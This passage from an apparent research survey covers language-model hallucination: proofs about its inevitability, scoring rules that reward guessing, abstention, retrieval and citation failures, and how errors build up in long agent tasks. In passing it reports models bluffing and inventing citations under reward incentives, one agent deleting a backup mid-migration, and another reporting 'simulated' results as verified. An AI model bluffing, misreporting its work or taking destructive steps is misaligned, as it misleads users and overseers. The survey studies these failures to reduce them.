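Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether giving up calibration is enough to prevent hallucination. Within Kalai and Vempala's original framework, they proved that a model can't hallucinate if it never produces statements outside its training data, but that any model that does produce them will almost certainly hallucinate some of the time, even if it is uncalibrated and however much training data it has. They assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which leaves out statements a model can work out, such as the sum of two numbers that never appeared together in training.

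Abstaining also takes memory, because a model must distinguish the facts it has stored from the ones it hasn't. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, analyse a model that has seen every fact in some domain and should reject everything else. The facts are random, like phone numbers, and false statements vastly outnumber them. A memory that accepts every fact and a share ε of the false statements needs at least log₂(1/ε) bits per fact, so halving the false-acceptance rate adds one bit per fact to the minimum. That minimum is about 6.6 bits per fact for a rate of 1% and about 10 for 0.1%.

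Guo and Li prove that when a model's memory is too limited to store every fact, the best strategy under the usual measure of prediction error is to assign high confidence to every true fact and equally high confidence to some false ones. This strategy is better than forgetting some facts or becoming less sure of all of them. They saw this tendency in small models trained on random strings and in larger models that they fine-tuned on invented ID numbers and real book numbers. A product can reduce false statements by setting a stricter threshold for answering, but it will then also refuse some questions whose answers the model has stored.

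### Proofs that no model can be free of error

Another group of proofs comes from the theory of computation and applies to every model, whatever its training. The best known, *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024), puts all the models in one numbered list and all the possible questions in another. It defines the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's output, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's output, and so on, so every model is wrong at least once. If the correct answer to each question must instead differ from the outputs of all the models up to that number, such as the first ten models for question 10, then each model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

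The argument is valid, but its assumptions leave it with little practical force. Xu and colleagues choose the correct answers to make the models fail, and the proof gives no reason to think that questions about refunds or birthdays have answers of this kind. The same construction would show that every computer program, including a payroll system, gets infinitely many questions wrong. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) gives a similar proof and calls the question that a given model gets wrong its "nemesis" query. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) acknowledges that the argument needs a standard of truth defined outside the set of models.

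Xu and colleagues also define a hallucination as any output that differs from the one correct output. Under that definition, Kalai and colleagues' database hallucinates whenever it answers "I don't know" to a question that has an answer. Much of the disagreement over whether hallucination is inevitable comes from this difference in definitions. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their theorem doesn't apply to models that get extra information from databases or tools. Most commercial products can include such tools.

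The proof also gives no error rate. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, point out that an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability of being asked. A model that failed only on questions more than a million words long would fail on infinitely many, but few customers would notice. The researchers prove that with enough good data and a suitable training method, the probability of hallucination can be made as small as desired. Their theorem assumes nothing about how answers relate to questions, so "enough" may mean examples of nearly every question that users are likely to ask. Training text with a singleton rate of 20% covers far too few of them.

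### Disputes over the cause

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject OpenAI's explanation and argue that hallucination follows from the transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models. In their view, a transformer only continues patterns of words, has no representation of what it doesn't know, and can't withhold an answer. They conclude that better incentives can't solve the problem and that a model needs an external component to check facts and block unsupported answers.

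Part of this is compatible with the theorem, which also implies that base models will produce errors but doesn't depend on the transformer design. The claim that a transformer can't withhold an answer is too strong. "I don't know" is a sequence of words like any other, and Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn to produce it. The question is whether the model does so when it lacks the answer. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier research showing that a model's internal activity carries information about whether its answers are correct. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post accompanying the paper, reports that gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions in a factual test, compared with 1% for the older o4-mini, and answered almost as many correctly. The newer model must mostly have declined questions it would have answered wrongly.

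A narrower criticism is that Kalai and colleagues name two causes without measuring how much each contributes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that a model may invent an answer because it can't retrieve the fact or because training rewarded it for answering rather than abstaining, and that a mathematical analysis of training can't separate these causes. The right fix depends on the cause, since better incentives won't supply a missing fact.

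Abstaining also doesn't complete a customer's task. Liu and colleagues describe an agent that has to submit a web form, but its internal picture of the page is missing the "Submit" button. A well-calibrated agent may report that it is unsure how to continue, which avoids a hallucination but leaves the form unsent.

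## What reduces hallucination and what remains

A model that lacks a fact can decline to answer (abstention) or look the fact up (retrieval). Developers rely on both, and each has its own drawbacks and errors.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests give a model one point for a right answer and nothing for any other response, so a wrong guess scores the same as "I don't know." A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, while a model that says "I don't know" has none. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* proves that abstaining never has the highest expected score under this rule, because some other response always has a chance of earning the point, whatever the model's beliefs about the answer.

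This matters because developers choose training data, methods and finished models partly by their scores on such tests. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that only WildBench gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. WildBench uses language models to grade replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale. But a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some hallucinations can get 5 or 6.

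An accuracy score can hide large differences in how often models give wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues report that on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini answered 75% incorrectly, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered only 26% incorrectly and declined to answer about half. Yet o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, with 24% correct to gpt-5-thinking-mini's 22%.

### How large a penalty should be

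Suppose a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. A model with probability p of being right can expect a score of

p − (1 − p) × L

from answering. This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). If t stands for that threshold, then

L = t/(1 − t).

A tester who wants answers only above 75% confidence sets t = 0.75, which makes the penalty for a wrong answer 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. At 80% confidence, answering has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it beats abstaining, which scores 0. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. A penalty of 1 corresponds to a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 9 to 90%. With no penalty, the threshold is zero and the score is ordinary accuracy.

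The tester can create the same incentives without negative marks by giving 1 point for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. At t = 0.75, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the guess has more than a 75% chance of being right.

A business can use the same formula, with L as the cost of a wrong answer divided by the value of a right one. If a correct reply about a guarantee is worth £2 to a furniture shop and a false one costs it £18, L is 9 and the chatbot should answer only when it is more than 90% confident. A trivia game could set a much lower threshold.

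All of this depends on discrimination, which was weak in many of the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested. A model that is 95% confident in every answer will clear a 90% threshold even when it is wrong.

### Telling the model what an error costs

Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question. In February 2026 they tried them on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 to see whether the scoring rule affects a developer's reasons for adopting a technique that reduces hallucination.

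The technique was a consistency check in which the model answers the question twice, independently, and compares the answers. If they agree, it gives the first one, and if they disagree, it abstains. The table shows the results when the question didn't mention scoring. The shares of wrong and unanswered questions were calculated from the published scores and are accurate to within a point or two.

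| Model | Right, wrong, unanswered without the check | Right, wrong, unanswered with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 28%, 1% | 61%, 9%, 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 44%, 7% | 42%, 14%, 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 47%, 4% | 36%, 15%, 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 30%, 33% | 34%, 20%, 46% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered accuracy for all four, so a developer who competes on accuracy has a reason to leave it out. In the remaining wrong answers, the model's two attempts agreed, so comparing them can't catch the error.

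Open rubrics, which state the penalty for errors in the question, removed the conflict. When the penalty was zero, the researchers had the model choose the better of its two attempts instead of abstaining, and accuracy rose by one or two points. When the penalty was one point, the check again improved every model's score.

Stating the penalty in the question also helped without the check. With a one-point penalty, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. With one exception, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but still not enough. At penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so abstaining on all 4,326 questions would have scored higher.

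The experiment shows that open rubrics would reward a developer for adopting the check. It doesn't show that training models against such rubrics would make them hallucinate less in ordinary use, where people rarely say how confident they want the model to be, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A product's owner could put a confidence threshold in the system prompt, but the negative scores suggest that current models would follow it only loosely. The check also takes much more compute, since it needs two answers and a comparison for every question.

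### Knowing more and bluffing more

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, that penalises wrong answers. It launched with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its main score adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives zero for abstentions, on a scale from −100 to 100. By the formula above, answering is worthwhile at any confidence over 50%.

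The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only in part. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 10 incorrectly, and declines the other 30. Its hallucination rate is 10/40, or 25%, although only 10 of its 70 answers, or 14%, are wrong.

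The rate can therefore rise even when the number of wrong answers stays the same. If the same model learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, it has 80 right, 10 wrong and 10 declined, and its hallucination rate doubles to 50%.

At launch, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and that the best scored only slightly above zero. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, at 26%, while a chart by Voronoi, a data-visualisation site, put the highest rates above 93%. Grok 4 had the best accuracy at launch but a hallucination rate of 64%.

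Scores have risen substantially since then. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, with 57% of questions answered correctly, and Grok 4.20 as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page.

Hallucination rates in September ranged from 1% to at least 70%. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the 1% rate, so it must have declined or only partly answered nearly every question it didn't get right. A program that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model, was at the high end. It got 67% of questions right, and its overall score of 43 implies that it got about 24% wrong, for a hallucination rate of about 73%.

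Artificial Analysis released a revised version in October 2026, without the questions that had become too easy. Models answer its 3,000 questions without tools. Scores on the published questions differ from scores on the private ones by only 0.2 points on average, so there is little sign that models have memorised the published ones.

On 1 November, before the release of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first with a score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The table breaks down two of these scores. The overall scores, Carbon's hallucination rate and Fable's accuracy are published figures, and the others are calculated from them.

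| Per 1,000 questions | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | about 585 | 680 |
| Wrong | about 45 | about 220 |
| Declined or partly right | about 370 | about 100 |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | about 69% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers roughly 95 more questions per 1,000 correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon. But on the questions it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer instead of declining about seven times in ten, compared with one time in nine for Gemini. Fable also gave almost five times as many wrong answers in total, so the gap isn't just an effect of how the rate is calculated.

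How often a model abstains can change greatly from one version to the next. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's. Such a large drop between neighbouring versions suggests that abstention depends heavily on the later stages of training, which developers control.

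Incentives are also shifting, though slowly. Kalai and colleagues argue that separate hallucination tests have little effect as long as headline scores reward guessing. Artificial Analysis includes AA-Omniscience in its headline Intelligence Index, but its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy 10% of the total weight and the hallucination rate 5%.

### What abstention costs a product

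For every 1,000 questions like these, a builder who chose Gemini 4 Carbon over Claude Fable 5.1 would give up 95 right answers to avoid 175 wrong ones. If leaving a question unanswered does no harm in itself, Carbon is the better choice whenever a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, which will be true of most advice about money or health.

But when a model leaves a question unanswered, the product has to send it to a person or another source, or apologize to the user. With Carbon, this would happen for more than a third of these questions. Gemini 4 Argon had an even lower hallucination rate, 4%, but its overall score was no higher than 46. It must therefore have got fewer than half of the questions right and left most of the others without a full answer. These questions are deliberately hard, so a shop's customers would get fewer refusals.

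When a model declines questions, it loses some correct answers. Kalai and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA twice. With no mention of scoring, it got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. When told that errors carried no penalty, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, and declined only 1.5%. The extra answers included nearly ten wrong ones for each right one, so few products would need them.

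The trade is worse for a stronger model because its guesses are more often right. The consistency check blocked one right answer from Gemini 3 Pro for every two wrong ones, so a product using the check would sometimes withhold correct answers from customers.

Models also decline some kinds of question more reliably than others. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and research papers and others about real but obscure ones. The models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and struggled more with the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training text contains nothing about an invented title but a little about an obscure one, which is enough to prompt a guess. If so, abstention is least reliable for the rare facts that, by Kalai and colleagues' lower bound, a base model is bound to get wrong.

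### Looking the answer up

Retrieval means fetching documents, such as a company's own files or web pages, and placing them in the model's input so that it can answer from them. It suits rare facts well, because a search engine may find a page with a fact that appeared only once in the training text, or never.

Web search works very well for short factual questions. GPT-5 got about half of SimpleQA right in Kalai and colleagues' experiment. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5-thinking reached 95.1% with web search. They note that about 3% of the benchmark's own answers are probably wrong, which leaves little room for a higher score.

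Google's FACTS benchmark also suggests that retrieval can make up for a good deal of missing knowledge. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% on questions it had to answer from memory and 73.2% on questions where it could search. GPT-5 scored 55.8% and 77.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and 83.8%. The three models' scores were much closer together with search than without it. The two sets of questions are different, so the difference between a model's two scores doesn't measure the effect of search exactly.

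Longer answers leave more room for error. Errors can start with the search itself, because a model needs enough background knowledge to search for the right thing. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a programmer's question about "MCP", which stands for Model Context Protocol. A model that expands it to "Multi Client Persistence" will search for that and get unhelpful pages. A search can also return an outdated page or a document about a different product with a similar name.

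Sometimes the search finds the right document but the model can't read it. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, and Fan and colleagues found that the models they tested couldn't open PDFs from the links in their search results. The model then has only the paper's title and perhaps a summary, and may fill in the details from memory.

A model can also misread a document it has in full. One part of the FACTS benchmark supplies the text and tests whether the model's response stays true to it. GPT-5 scored 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 62.1%. The models didn't have to search for the text, so better search wouldn't have improved these scores.

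In the last kind of failure, the model cites a real and relevant source for a claim that the source doesn't support. This is the hardest kind for a reader to notice, because someone who clicks the link and sees the right title will probably be reassured. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, a model wrote that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA. The citation was correct in every detail, but the paper says that the answers should not change over time, which is close to the opposite.

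Each of these failures needs a different repair, such as improving the search index, adding software that extracts text from PDFs, or giving the model shorter passages. The record of a run shows which documents the search returned, so it is the place to start looking for the fault.

### HalluHard with and without search

Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to catch unsupported claims in long answers. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, published research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions in each conversation. The model being tested is instructed to cite a source for every factual claim.

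To score the answers in law, research and medicine, the researchers took up to five claims from each response. An automated judge built on GPT-5-mini then looked for each claim's cited source and read its full text, including PDFs. A claim counted as a hallucination if the source didn't exist, was wrongly identified or didn't support the claim. For programming, the judge read the whole response and failed it if it contained any made-up software package, function or setting.

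The table gives the percentage of claims, or of responses for programming, that failed.

| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
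| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

On average, search halved the failures of Claude Opus 4.5 and cut those of GPT-5.2-thinking by more than a quarter. But GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse on legal questions with search, and Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on programming with search.

On the research questions, search removed most bad references but left many claims that the cited source didn't support. The share of claims with a bad reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking. The share that the source didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking, even though the sources it named with search were nearly always real.

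Claude cited more encyclopedia-style pages, while GPT more often cited research papers, many of which it couldn't open. This may explain why GPT scored worse despite citing better sources. If so, a tool for reading PDFs might have removed much of the difference in their scores.

On legal questions without search, more reasoning cut GPT-5.2's failure rate from 46.4% with no reasoning to 25.7% with the most, although the medium setting did worse than the low one. Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate stayed at about 45% at every setting. Both models cited more sources as they reasoned more, which gave them more opportunities to be wrong.

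In the subjects that required citations, failures became more common in later rounds. A model's earlier answers stay in its input, and between 3% and 20% of the bad references from the first round reappeared later. In programming, failures became less common, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower, such as how to fix one function.

These percentages are not error rates for everyday use. Fan and colleagues picked topics where details are scarce, and half of the research questions came from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. The models also had to cite a source for everything, and without search they had to cite from memory, which partly explains the very high figures. Each model's average combines rates per claim with rates per response, so it is useful for comparing models but has no simple meaning.

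The judge makes mistakes too. It agreed with human annotators 87.9% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, while the two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. That check covered only ten responses, with about 120 claims. Errors on this scale could move the results by several points, but they are too small to account for a failure rate of 30% or 50%.

GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 are now several versions old, and newer models may well do better on HalluHard. Search did not solve the problem of checking each claim against the text of its source, and that checking doesn't depend on how much a model has memorised.

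### Legal research tools

Lawyers were among the first professionals to buy products built on retrieval. Legal publishers already had large, well-edited databases of cases, and some advertised that a model connected to these databases would avoid hallucination or give only genuine citations.

In 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford University tested that promise in *Hallucination-Free?*, published in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2025. They put legal questions to Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis and to two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, which was better than GPT-4 without a legal database but far from what the advertising had suggested. The researchers counted a response as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that didn't support it, so a tool could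 fail while citing only real cases.

Those results describe products from 2024, and the models inside such tools have changed several times since. HalluHard is close to a follow-up, because 200 of its 250 legal questions come from the Stanford test, but it tests general-purpose models that search the open web instead of a publisher's database. With search, 33.0% of the claims the judge checked were unsupported for Claude Opus 4.5, and 35.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking.

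The Stanford and HalluHard figures don't rule out improvement between 2024 and early 2026, because they measure different things. Stanford counts whole responses, while HalluHard counts single claims, and a response with several claims has several chances to fail. The HalluHard models would probably look worse than 33% by Stanford's measure, but they also had no legal database and had to cite a source for every claim. Both tests found the same type of error. Search makes it much more likely that a cited case exists, but does less to ensure that the case supports the point. Lawyers have been embarrassed in court for filing invented citations, but a real case that doesn't support the point takes longer to find because somebody has to read it.

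Newer tests of legal work have started to penalize hallucinations. Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms, has a benchmark in which an agent reads case documents and writes memos, summaries of witness testimony and similar documents. In September 2026, the version that Artificial Analysis runs used a single language model to grade each piece of work against a list of criteria. The current version has 120 tasks in 24 areas of law, uses three judges, and also checks the agent's work against the case files for hallucinations. One material hallucination reduces the score for a task to zero, even if the work meets every other criterion.

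That rule is much harsher than the one-point penalty in AA-Omniscience, and it probably better reflects the harm an error does in legal work. A partner who finds one false statement in a memo has to check all the others before relying on any of them, so the memo saves very little time.

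## How errors build up over a long task

The more statements a memo contains, the more likely it is that at least one of them is false. Long tasks have the same problem, because an agent has to get many steps right in a row. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, regardless of what came before, and a single failed step spoils the task. The chance of completing n steps is then

p^n.

Errors build up over the steps of a task as they do over repeated attempts in pass^k. An agent that has a 99% chance of getting each step right finishes a 100-step task only 37% of the time.

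| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

To finish 1,000 steps 99% of the time, an agent needs a success rate of about 99.999% per step, or one error in 100,000 steps.

The formula can also be turned round to give the number of steps H that an agent completes with probability s:

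H = ln(s) / ln(p).

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. Raising its accuracy to 99.5% doubles that length to 138 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that gains that look negligible on a single-step test can therefore greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete.

How quickly errors build up depends on the per-step error rate, which is the chance that a step goes wrong given that the earlier steps went right. The formula makes three assumptions that don't hold for real agents: this rate is constant, errors are never repaired, and all tasks are equally difficult.

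### A half-life for agents

Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured task length by the minutes a person would need. The data came from METR, a research organisation that tested agents on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity and similar fields, and measured how long people took to do them. In Ord's model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, which statisticians call a constant hazard rate. The agent's success rate therefore falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

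If that length is T50, the chance of finishing a task of t minutes is

S(t) = 0.5^(t/T50).

Setting S(t) to 0.8 and taking logarithms gives the task length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time: t/T50 = ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32. For 99% success, the ratio is ln(0.99)/ln(0.5), about one seventieth. An agent that finishes half of all one-hour tasks would reach 80% only on tasks of about 19 minutes, and 99% only on tasks of about 52 seconds. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the length by about ten.

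METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, succeeded 50% of the time on 59-minute tasks and 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks. The ratio of those lengths is 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to the 0.32 that a constant hazard rate would give, since the data are noisy. Human results fit a constant hazard rate less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and still more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, where a constant hazard rate would give 0.4%.

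*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers another explanation that fits the data about as well. It treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like a chess opponent's, instead of treating the task as a chain of steps. In the simplest version, an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks of h minutes completes a task of t minutes with probability h/(h + t). The length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is then a quarter of the 50% length, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the 99% length is 1/99 of the 50% length.

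In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after another researcher fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. This is the Weibull curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t/c)^k),

where c sets the time scale. With k = 1 the hazard rate is constant, with k below 1 it falls as the task goes on, and with k above 1 it rises. The fitted values were around 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people.

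The choice of curve greatly affects the estimated length of task that an agent can complete with high reliability. With k = 0.6, an agent that finishes half of all one-hour tasks would reach 99% success only on tasks of about three seconds, rather than 52 seconds. METR's curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull curve, but Ord notes that its estimate of the task length for 99% success is twenty times as long. A buyer who needs 99% success therefore can't work out how long a task to give an agent from the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

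### When easy and hard tasks are mixed

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make an agent seem to become safer the further it gets, even if the hazard rate stays constant within each task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of failure per minute, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The agent would finish 74% of the easy 30-minute tasks and 4% of the hard ones, an average of 39%. If every task had the same constant hazard rate, it would finish 0.39², or 15%, of 60-minute tasks. With this mixture it would finish 27%, because nearly all the remaining successes are on easy tasks, which have the lower failure rate.

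Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves of the kinds fitted to METR's data can't show that the hazard rate falls during a task. Tasks with rising hazard rates can produce the same average curve if their difficulty varies enough.

Running each task more than once provides the missing information. In the example, two runs of the same 30-minute task both succeed 27% of the time, the same rate at which single runs succeed at 60 minutes. The two figures match whenever the hazard rate is constant within each task. If the hazard rate falls during a task, two 30-minute runs both succeed less often than a single run succeeds at 60 minutes, and if it rises, they both succeed more often.

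Zhao applied this test to METR's repeated runs and found no evidence of a falling rate for any model. In the older of METR's two data sets, the results pointed to a rising rate for the five most capable models. In the newer set, they pointed to a rising rate for nine of the ten most capable models, but for none of the ten when the analysis included only tasks that METR had timed people doing.

The test assumes that runs of a task are independent, that the mix of difficulty is the same at every length, and that a long task behaves like a short one that goes on for longer. METR's data can't confirm any of these assumptions. Even a real rise might mean only that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. Researchers need to observe the same task at several lengths to tell these explanations apart.

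### Errors that lead to more errors

In an experiment of this kind, Sinha and colleagues gave a model a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no outside knowledge or planning, so any failure comes from not carrying out simple steps correctly.

In the main experiment, models answered without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69, so its accuracy must have dropped along the way.

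To find out why, the researchers edited the earlier turns in the model's input so that a chosen share of its past answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as right if the model added the correct number to its previous total, so an error in that total did not by itself make the new answer wrong.

Even when the record contained no errors, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which Sinha and colleagues attribute to the longer input. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 stayed nearly perfect. But the more errors the record contained, the less accurate models of every size became. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They argue that it happens because training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

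Reasoning before answering removed the effect in Qwen3 models. They were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right, possibly because their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Models that didn't reason improved when the researchers deleted earlier turns from the input, but telling them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

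Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. The researchers looked for the longest list of words each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. No model that answered directly could handle more than six words. Among reasoning models, the limit was 120 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2,176 for GPT-5. If the error rate was constant, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet one in 2,000.

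The models tested are from 2025, and the task is artificial. A real agent would add with a calculator, and it has to choose its actions as well as carry them out. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent tests, including GAIA and a simulated web shop. But the experiment with reasoning models shows that errors don't have to lead to more errors.

### Mistakes that agents repair

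An agent can also notice and correct its mistakes. Suppose it gets 99% of its steps right and corrects nine in ten of its mistakes before they do harm. Then only one step in 1,000 does lasting damage, and its chance of completing a 100-step task rises from 37% to 90%.

Many of the mistakes agents make don't cause the task to fail. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had experts label 8,509 steps in 1,000 agent runs from four benchmarks. In successful runs, 4% to 14% of steps were wrong, depending on the benchmark. Successful customer-service runs averaged 12.6 steps, about one of which was wrong.

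In failed runs, between 32% and 65% of steps were wrong. The researchers conclude that runs fail because mistakes accumulate, not because of a single bad step, but the figures don't establish this. Under the labelling rules, every step that depended on an earlier error counted as wrong until the agent corrected that error, so one uncorrected mistake near the start could account for most of the wrong steps in a run.

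Whether a model can repair an error also depends on the kind of work. A model solving an equation can go back to the last correct line, but an agent can't take back an email it sent to the wrong customer.

### Where long tasks break

If an agent completes each part of a task 80% of the time, the simple formula gives success rates of 80%, 64%, 51% and 41% as the number of parts grows from one to four, so each added part lowers the rate by less than the one before. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on HORIZON, a benchmark that adds subtasks to existing tasks in web browsing, operating systems, databases and simulated robotics. In more than 3,100 runs, success instead held steady or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply.

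Performance on web tasks collapsed after a few added subtasks, while performance on database and operating-system tasks held up longer. Robotics tasks became much harder with even a small extension. The drop is consistent with the chance of failure rising as a task goes on, but some of the added subtasks may have been harder than the originals. Newer models would probably get further before their performance dropped.

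Wang and colleagues sorted the failures into seven categories. Problems that arise while the agent works, such as bad plans, misread instructions and repeated mistakes, made up 72.5%. The other 27.5% came from limits of the agent's design, such as lost memory, forgotten constraints and false assumptions. In one planning error, an agent moving a database deleted the backup before the transfer had finished. In another case, an agent failed to remove deleted records from an early table, which inflated every later result based on it.

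A language model assigned these categories. It agreed well with a human annotator on a sample of 40 failures, but two human annotators agreed less well with each other, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) reviewed 1,547 papers on long tasks. They call the assumption that errors are independent "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". In the evidence they discuss, runs tend to either go well or fail badly. Their main example is Vending-Bench, in which an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business over runs that can exceed 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes got stuck in a loop and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly linked to the context window filling up, so a larger window alone would probably not prevent them.

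An average error rate doesn't show this split. A business could plan more easily for an agent that is slightly less profitable every week than for one that does well for months and then stops restocking its machines.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traced failures to their source in 95 failed runs, mostly on research questions. The original fault typically occurred in the first fifth of the run, but the failure became visible much later. Of these faults, 42% were wrong decisions made with adequate information and 26% were made-up facts or results.

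In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only about one in ten of those cases. One agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. In 31% of runs, something flagged a problem, but no response fully removed the fault. Usually the agent made a new plan that changed its next action but kept the false belief, so the same problem came back in another form.

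The study looked only at failed runs, so it can't show how often agents catch such errors and go on to succeed. Claude annotated the runs, and there was no check of agreement between human annotators. But in 59% of the runs where both Claude and human labellers had marked the original fault, Claude's choice was within one step of theirs.

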